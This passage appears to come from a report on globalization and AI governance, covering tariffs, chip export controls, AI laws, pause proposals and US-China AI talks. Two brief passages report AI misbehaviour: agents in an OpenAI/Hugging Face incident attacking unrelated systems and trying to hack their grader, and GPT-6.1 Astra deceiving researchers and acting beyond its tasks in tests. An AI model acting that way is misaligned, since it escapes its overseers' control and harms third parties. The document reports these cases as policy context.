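| Growth, percent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade | −0.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Services trade | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 26.1 |
| World output | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 11.8 |

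Goods trade grew faster than output in 2025 and 2026, the years of the highest American tariffs. From 2023 to 2026 as a whole it grew slightly less than output, because it shrank in 2023, before those tariffs. Services trade grew about twice as fast as output, although part of that growth was travel recovering from the pandemic. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* gives a higher forecast for goods trade, with growth of over 5 percent in 2026. It puts total trade in goods and services that year about 3 percent above its trend since 2010.

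Trade might have grown even faster without the tariffs, so these totals do not rule out an effect. But they make it hard to argue that one large country can reverse globalization on its own. The United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's goods imports. If it cut its imports by a tenth and no other country changed its trade, world trade would fall by about 1.3 percent, less than a normal year's growth.

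The outcome also depended on what other governments did. The WTO says the tariffs did less harm than it had expected partly because retaliation was limited, and also because the tariffs were suspended until August 2025 and had many exemptions. The World Bank notes that many countries were negotiating new trade agreements. In the 1930s, by contrast, many governments raised barriers within a few years of each other. Cheap transport let Chinese firms sell to Africa what they could no longer sell to America, but African governments also had to admit the goods.

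The rules of trade changed more than the amount of trade. The WTO estimates that the share of world goods trade on its standard terms, under which a country charges every member the same tariff, fell from about 80 percent at the end of 2024 to 72 percent in February 2026. The Supreme Court's decision raised the share by 4.9 points, and the replacement tariff lowered it by 3.4 points four days later.

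Trade policy since 2018 has had a large effect on which countries trade with each other but, so far, a much smaller effect on how much the world trades. According to Reuters' account of the WTO's October report, the broader trade split between rival blocs had eased, while the split between the United States and China had accelerated.

### How much of the growth came from AI equipment

A boom in one kind of product could hide the effect of tariffs on trade in other products. The WTO counts chips, processors, data transmission equipment and similar products as "AI-enabling goods". Trade in them rose by 21.9 percent in 2025, from $3.43 trillion to $4.18 trillion. They made up a sixth of world goods trade that year but 42 percent of its growth in value, and 47 percent of the growth in the first half of 2026.

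AI's contribution was probably smaller than that. The same list of goods already made up about 13 percent of world trade in 2022, before most of the boom, so it must include many chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. The WTO attributes part of the increase to a normal recovery in electronics after two weak years. Higher prices for energy and AI equipment also raised the dollar value of trade. World goods trade grew by 15 percent in dollars in the first half of 2026 but only 3.5 percent in volume.

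World trade would still have grown in 2025 without the AI boom, but not by much. Trade grew 7 percent by value, and AI-enabling goods contributed about 3 points of that. Gold, medicines and the ingredients for weight-loss drugs contributed at least 2 more, which leaves roughly 2 points for everything else, including cars, clothes, food and machinery.

In the United States, the boom in AI-enabling goods hid a decline in other imports. The next table divides the year-on-year growth of quarterly US imports in 2025 between the two groups.

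| Quarter of 2025 | Percentage points from AI-enabling goods | Percentage points from other goods |
|---|---|---|
| First | +4.9 | +20.2 |
| Second | +4.8 | −4.1 |
| Third | +4.1 | −6.6 |
| Fourth | +7.9 | −11.4 |

Importers rushed to bring in goods before the tariffs took effect, which explains the high imports in the first quarter. Some of the later decline happened because they were using up those stocks. But imports of goods other than AI-enabling ones fell 1.2 percent over the whole year, even though this figure includes the early rush and many products exempt from the new tariffs. Imports of the goods that Americans paid the tariffs on must have fallen more. Total imports rose 4.4 percent only because imports of AI-enabling goods rose 38.3 percent.

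The American government had exempted most chips, servers and other AI equipment from its new tariffs, so the rapid growth of trade in these goods is weak evidence that technology overpowered policy or that trade can withstand tariffs. The demand certainly came from AI companies and not from any trade agreement. AI investment also draws in unusually many imports. Studies that the WTO cites suggest that 70 to 90 cents of each dollar spent on computer and AI equipment goes on imports, compared with less than 2 cents for construction.

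Both the exemptions and the investment could end. In its March report, the WTO called the boom's duration "a big question mark" for 2026 and beyond.

### The Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

Trade depends on safe shipping routes as well as open markets. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, which leads to the Suez Canal. American and European warships shot down missiles and drones, but most container lines still sent their ships around the southern tip of Africa. According to the World Bank, traffic through the canal has not returned to its earlier level.

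The detour around Africa means that shipping lines need more ships to carry the same cargo. If a round trip between Asia and Europe takes 70 days through the canal and 90 days around Africa, a line needs nine ships to carry what seven carried before. The ships and containers are as good as ever, but each carries less cargo in a year, and the line burns more fuel to move the same amount. World trade nevertheless grew by 4.1 percent in 2024, when the attacks were at their worst. Shipping lines could pay for the detour because sea transport was already so cheap.

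Ships bound for ports inside the Persian Gulf have no alternative to the Strait of Hormuz. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, traffic through the strait fell from 138 vessels a day to almost none, according to the WTO's March report. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas and about a third of its fertilizer normally pass through it. The World Bank calls this the largest disruption to oil supply on record.

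The damage was greatest close to the strait. By October, the WTO expected the Middle East's exports to fall by 17.2 percent in 2026 and its imports by 15.4 percent. Countries farther away were hurt by shortages of goods they imported from the Gulf. In 2025, Thailand had bought 70 percent of its imported urea, a common fertilizer, from the Gulf, and India had bought 40 percent. Even so, between March and October the WTO doubled its forecast for growth in world goods trade. It attributed the increase partly to supply chains that had adapted to the shortages, as Associated Press' *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026) reports, and partly to AI spending.

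No tariff or trade agreement caused either disruption, so neither counts as trade policy. In a decomposition, both would appear as higher transport costs and might be attributed to technology, even though the ships had not changed. Cheap transport had depended all along on navies keeping the routes safe and on governments not fighting wars across them.

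## Attempts to steer AI, 2022 to 2026

The United States exempted most AI equipment from its new tariffs, but it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Governments and companies have since tried several other ways to influence AI. Most were meant to change how fast AI develops, what safeguards it has, or which countries and people benefit from it, and hardly any were meant to decide whether it spreads at all.

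### How the chip controls work

*Export controls* are government limits on selling listed goods abroad. The American controls on AI chips mainly affect distribution, because they determine which countries can buy the most computing power. Supporters also hope the controls will slow Chinese developers. A company needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship a sufficiently powerful chip to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

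The first rule, of October 2022, used two tests. One was a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800. The other test was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed the A100's connection and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later the government dropped the connection test and added stricter limits, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to stay below them.

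| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection, gigabytes per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Blocked from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Possible with a license since January 2026 |

The policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration canceled them just before companies had to comply. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow H200 sales, for 25 percent of the revenue. By the government's measure, the H200 is more than three times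 as powerful as the A100, which the first rule had blocked.

In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Until then they had applied to the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements, because the government sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

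The new rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is too early to measure any effect, and press reports disagree about when the rule starts. Tang reports that it took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days.

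### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Some of the best evidence that the controls mattered comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek trained V3, a very capable model it released that December, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800, like the A800, to pass the connection test of 2022. Many people took V3 as proof that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence of a gap in the first rule than of what a Chinese company could do without American chips.

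Chinese developers have since remained close behind, and their best models still trail the best American ones by some months. *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, describes two Chinese releases from mid-2026. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 briefly ranked first among open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) on an independent index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world.

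That gap alone does not show what the controls achieved, because their effect depends on how far behind Chinese companies would have been with unlimited chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* partly credits the controls for the democracies' substantial lead in computing power. That is plausible, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and has lobbied for the controls.

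Chinese developers can also make up for some of the missing computing power by *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the work of finding good answers, and chip controls don't stop others from copying them. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but it is common and not in itself illegal.

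It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the chip controls have held back Chinese developers' own research more than the small gap between the models suggests.

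The controls may also have strengthened China's chip industry. According to *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Beijing began spending billions of dollars on the industry after the 2022 controls and created a fierce competitor to American firms. But China had already set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, so the controls can at most have sped up an existing policy.

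Chinese companies have also ordered few H200s since the United States began allowing their sale to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because the companies were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government had discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025. As with other trade, the volume of chip sales depends on policy in both countries.

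### The suspension of two Claude models

The US government briefly stopped the use of two American AI models in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Under its terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States.

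Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Critics complained that the review program was voluntary in name only, because a company that refused to cooperate might face retaliation. They also complained that the program had no written standards or right of appeal.

The suspension lasted only 18 days and affected two models from one company, so it did not stop AI from spreading. But it showed that a government can take a leading model off the market almost immediately when the developer is within its jurisdiction. The US government cannot do the same to an open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded.

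### What the AI laws require

Legislatures have mostly regulated the form of AI development by requiring companies to plan for dangers and report on them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarize the three main American state laws, which apply to large developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general models.

| Law | Timetable | Main duties |
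|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | General-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Document the model, summarize its training data and follow copyright law; for the most capable models, also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft |

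The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. These were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for the same company.

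Companies have responded to these laws mostly with documents and promises. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, but it had already published a safety policy in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, and Meta refused. None of this shows that a company trained or released a model differently because of the law.

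An older law had a clearer effect. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT under EU privacy rules, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving users more control over their data.

SB 53 may also make it harder for companies to ignore safety promises they made voluntarily, because a company can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. But each company still decides most of what its framework promises.

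Amodei no longer thinks disclosure laws are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic had supported them while the risks were uncertain, because rules written too early might have targeted the wrong dangers. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI like aircraft, with mandatory tests and a government power to block a model's release. Anthropic also published a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI. The framework is still only a company's proposal, but it is one of the few efforts to address how AI's gains and losses are distributed within a country.

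### The 2023 letter for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk.

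No leading company agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. Anthropic and Google released new models before the end of the year, and Musk started his own AI company. The letter drew wider public attention to the risks of AI but had no visible effect on the pace of development. Unlike the dockworkers who refused to unload containerships, most of the signatories could not stop the work they objected to.

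Amodei (2026) still believes that the pause made little sense in 2023, and asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* what developers would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act independently in any coherent way or carry out significant deception, so he thinks studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the problem.

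A pause in 2023 could still have given governments time to prepare laws and inspections. Amodei's complaint in his June essay that legislation moves far more slowly than AI strengthens this objection.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

The next large appeal came in July 2026, when 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September.

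Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

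His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
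3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thought that slowing AI development to delay critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He did not want to halt the training of models.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), a personal newsletter, recounts the first reactions. Within hours, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

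The Internet Governance Project had already criticized the employees' letter, which Anthropic supported, for a contradiction that Amodei's plan shares. Slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation, but Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. Amodei answers that a lead in chips gives American companies room to slow down without falling behind. He may well be right about the companies, but their lead gives China little reason to slow down with them.

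### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September, two weeks after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

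OpenAI canceled a product it had been about to sell, so the decision was more than a statement of principle. But its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, only about a month after the canceled one was due to launch. The company explained the decision by its own standards and did not mention any law. It could lower those standards later, particularly if a competitor moved ahead.

### What companies have done since the essay

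On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump had thus accepted part of Amodei's first step two weeks after rejecting Amodei's reason for it.

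Anthropic has taken that step furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun working with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive information from what the team publishes.

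Anthropic used that right extensively in the first major report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. The public therefore learned more than it would have without the evaluators, but has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

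The report also suggests that the industry is far from slowing down. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment came less than two months after Amodei's essay, too soon to judge whether his plan will work, but it confirms the acceleration he gave as his first reason.

The second step, coordination among companies in democracies, has made less progress. The accord's reported terms cover safety checks, not the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposed a law in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, and pace the most advanced development in general. He wrote that a complete stop would be neither feasible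 nor desirable. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Some people who want AI to slow down doubt that Anthropic can lead the way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but called even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes a leading company will draw competitors toward better practices, but Mowshowitz objected that a company racing to stay ahead also pushes its competitors to race.

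### Talks between the United States and China

The third step has produced some agreements, but none has a known way to check compliance. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page with few details.

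Such a channel could be useful even though it restricts nobody. For example, if AI agents attacked a power company in one country, its government could ask the other government whether the attack was deliberate before deciding how to respond. The channel would not make an attack less likely, and it depends on both sides answering honestly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations, and the second description would leave many smaller uses of force outside the agreement. He also mentioned other safeguards but did not describe them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

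The idea had a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers much more, which also makes it harder to apply. For example, a person who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is "involved", even though a computer has made nearly all the decisions.

These are political commitments that either government could abandon without legal penalty. By contrast, the American chip controls that tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting are law, and companies that break them face fines and prosecution. The United States has so far used binding rules to compete with China but voluntary ones to cooperate with it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks cooperation will stay limited. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she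 said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes strong joint action hard.

### Local limits on data centers

Developers need land, electricity and often water for their data centers, and local governments control much of this. Trump backed building more data centers when he announced the accord (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), but many residents do not want one nearby. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion.

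Blocking a project in one place often changes only where or how a company builds it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large proposed data center, which was outside the city limits and would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site and said it would use a cooling system that needs far less water. That same month, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year, but companies could still apply to other towns.

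Even a national limit can move construction across the border. Singapore stopped approving most new data centers in 2019 because they needed so much electricity and land, and resumed in 2022. Many companies built in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor instead. Malaysia's data centers later rented computing power to Chinese companies, which is one reason the American chip rule of November 2026 singles out Malaysia.

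## Does the history of trade carry over to AI?

Singapore's limits moved data centers to Malaysia, much as American tariffs moved Chinese exports to other markets. Despite such parallels, even if technology did far more than trade policy to bring about globalization, governments might still have been able to stop globalization, and they might still be able to steer AI.

### A small cause can still be a veto

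A government can have the power to stop something that it did little to cause. Suppose a country's ports and telephone lines could handle trade worth 10 billion dollars, and its government allows 80 percent of that, so trade is 8 billion. Better technology then raises the potential to 100 billion, and the government relaxes its rules slightly to allow 90 percent, so trade rises to 90 billion. Measured in logarithms, technology accounts for 95 percent of the increase. Yet the government could still cut trade to 10 billion by allowing only 10 percent of the potential, or end it by allowing none.

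Technology gets most of the credit for globalization only because trade rules hardly changed. The American embargo on China banned all trade, and trade collapsed after 1929 even though the steamships and cables were still in service.

In *Globalization without a US Hegemon*, Trebesch (2026) similarly argues that if technology were the main driver of globalization, integration should still be deepening today, because technology has kept advancing. He blames geopolitics for the slowdown. The slowdown is weaker evidence than the embargo, because containers and broadband may already have delivered most of their gains, in which case trade would have slowed even if geopolitical tensions had been lower.

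A veto over AI is also harder to use than a veto over trade. Two governments have to allow a shipment, so either can stop it. A country can develop AI within its own borders with only its own government's permission, and an American ban would not bind China. But most countries import their AI chips, so a government that can block trade in chips has a partial veto over AI in other countries.

### Laws that do not mention AI

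Public policy helped shape both the container and broadband, whatever effect trade policy had. For AI, the closest equivalent of a trade agreement is a law or treaty written specifically for it. Even if all such laws and treaties turn out to be weak, governments can still use copyright, competition law, professional licensing, electricity permits and their own purchasing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

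Companies also influence the form a technology takes, and that form can later look like the only one possible. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators use electric motors instead of burning natural gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers bought decades ago.

The history of trade could not prove that AI is steerable, either. Even if tariff cuts had caused all of globalization, AI might differ from trade in ways that put it beyond any government's control, so the arguments about AI need to be tested separately.

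### What exactly is inevitable?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. A New York Times writer who tried to live without AI for 48 hours counted spam filters and the software that manages electricity grids and grocery deliveries, and came to believe he would have to collect rainwater and forage for food. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that avoiding only generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, would have been easy.

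People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for a much bigger one. Karpf, a general AI sceptic, accepts that programmers find AI coding tools useful and will go on using them. That makes it very likely that such tools will stay, but it does not show that AI will replace every worker or that companies must release new models at the present rate.

### Independent discovery

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival.

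Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that if one inventor gave up, another would soon succeed. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminum. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact with each other developed irrigation, writing and bureaucracy. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

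Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, and that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. He also thinks no evidence could count against the theory, because if a society lacks some technology, a believer can always reply that it will come later or that it was not important enough.

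The Aztec example applies less today because the Aztecs had no contact with anyone who used carts. In a connected world, one inventor anywhere may be enough for a technology to spread. But simultaneous inventors often depend on the same things, so governments have more influence than the examples suggest.

Suppose ten groups each have a 50 percent chance of making a discovery in any one year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 99.9 percent, and it is still 99.8 percent if one group stops. But if all ten need the same scarce equipment, and a restriction on it cuts each group's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40 percent in one year and 92 percent over five years. Restricting something every group needs can therefore delay a discovery by several years, even when stopping one group would barely delay it.

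Hall did his experiments in a woodshed, so a government had little to restrict. A developer of frontier AI, by contrast, needs thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a town.

Barnett and colleagues write that postponing or regulating a technology may be possible, and that only giving it up entirely seems beyond human ability. Their argument is therefore mainly about *whether* AI arrives, and it is compatible with Amodei's plan for a delay of a year or two. They would oppose the delay because they think full automation is desirable, but that is a separate claim. Someone could accept that automation is coming and still want it to come slowly.

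### Profit

Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is worth too much money to pass up. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If this holds for nearly every job, companies that replace workers will eventually beat companies that sell workers better tools.

Karpf agrees that a new technology "bends toward money" but points out that regulation changes what is profitable. Suppose an AI agent that decides insurance claims would earn a company 50 million dollars a year and wrongly deny customers 80 million in claims. If the customers bear the loss, the company will use the agent. If courts make the company pay, the same agent would lose it 30 million a year, so the company will improve the agent or keep people in charge of the decisions.

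The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave another reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a technology from using it widely, which takes time because organizations have to change how they work. Factories needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings around them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and customers also slow adoption until the technology is safe enough. Cruise, for example, lost its California permit for driverless cars in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding.

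This is a good reason to expect that hospitals, banks and courts will have time to decide how they use AI. It is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on customers adopting AI. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were carrying out a task when they did so, and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first.

Drago questions whether profit explains the AI boom. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with wealthy donors who expected no return. Google published the research behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret. He thinks people can direct innovation again, as governments did when they subsidized solar and wind power until they could compete with coal.

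Renewable energy is only a partial analogy for AI. Electricity from a wind turbine runs the same appliances as electricity from coal, so customers lose nothing by switching. Drago hopes that AI designed to assist people will compete with AI designed to replace them, but an employer who wants to cut wages may not see the two as equivalent. Barnett and colleagues similarly think countries could restrict nuclear power only because coal and gas did much the same job.

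Profit may also fail to sustain the current pace of AI development. Karpf, interviewed by Riley (2026) in *Back to the Futurity*, compared AI with broadband, which companies greatly overbuilt before the crash of the early 2000s. The internet survived that crash. A similar crash in AI would probably leave the technology in use but make the next generation of models harder to finance.

### Rivalry between states

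Rhodes (2026), who was deputy national security adviser to President Obama, complains in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that governments and AI companies both say they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described in 2015 how competition can make a choice look forced. He called the mechanism *military–economic adaptationism*. In outline, it works like this:

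1. Societies try different technologies and ways of organizing themselves.
2. Some of these make a society richer or stronger in war.
3. Its rivals copy them, or lose markets, territory or even their independence.
4. Eventually nearly every surviving society has adopted them, including many that would have preferred not to.

The pressure to adopt a technology comes from other people using it to compete, not from the technology itself. For Dafoe, this also means that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. A study of one country over ten years will find people arguing and making real choices, but a study of the whole world over several centuries may find that most of those choices made little difference to the outcome.

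The same pressure can push two governments into a race even if both would rather slow down. Suppose each rates the outcome 3 if both slow their AI development and 1 if both race. A government that races alone gets 4, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Racing gives the better score whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. But suppose they agree to slow down, inspectors can detect cheating within weeks, and the honest side then starts racing too. A cheater can expect a score close to 1 instead of 4, so it does better to keep the agreement and get 3. Whether the governments race therefore depends on how well each can check on the other, which they can work to improve.

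Rhodes thinks the United States cannot "beat" China, because China already has advanced AI. He calls the feeling of powerlessness an illusion and lists rules a government could set, including safety tests before release, reports of dangerous incidents and a ban on certain uses. The race with China is a weak objection to some of these rules. Reporting an incident takes a company a few days' work and would hardly change who is ahead. A long delay before each release would affect the race more.

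Being slightly behind may also matter less than the word "race" suggests. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, affect military strength broadly and after a delay, largely by raising productivity in the wider economy. If AI follows this pattern, a country could release its best model six months later and lose little, provided people in its factories and offices learn to use AI well. Hacking is a likely exception, because a model that can break into computers is immediately useful to an army.

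Nuclear weapons are the hardest test case, and both sides cite them as evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. In a Bluesky thread, the climate researcher Aaron Thierry (2026) recalls President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s; nine have them today. Treaties and controls did not stop the most determined governments, but they probably helped keep the number far below what Kennedy feared.

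### AI that speeds up its own development

Froman lists recursive self-improvement among the reasons AI feels unstoppable, and trade offers no parallel to it. Containers did not design better containerships.

The strongest version of this argument starts from Amodei's complaint that legislation moves more slowly than AI. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and AI capability, on some measure, doubles every six months. Models will then be 16 times as capable when the law passes as when work on it began. If AI research by AI systems cuts the doubling time to three months, they will be 256 times as capable. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, so such a speedup is not purely hypothetical.

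Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that faster progress in the laboratory does not remove the limits outside it. An AI system may design a drug in an afternoon, but a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years. These limits apply less to AI research, where an AI system can run many of the experiments on computers.

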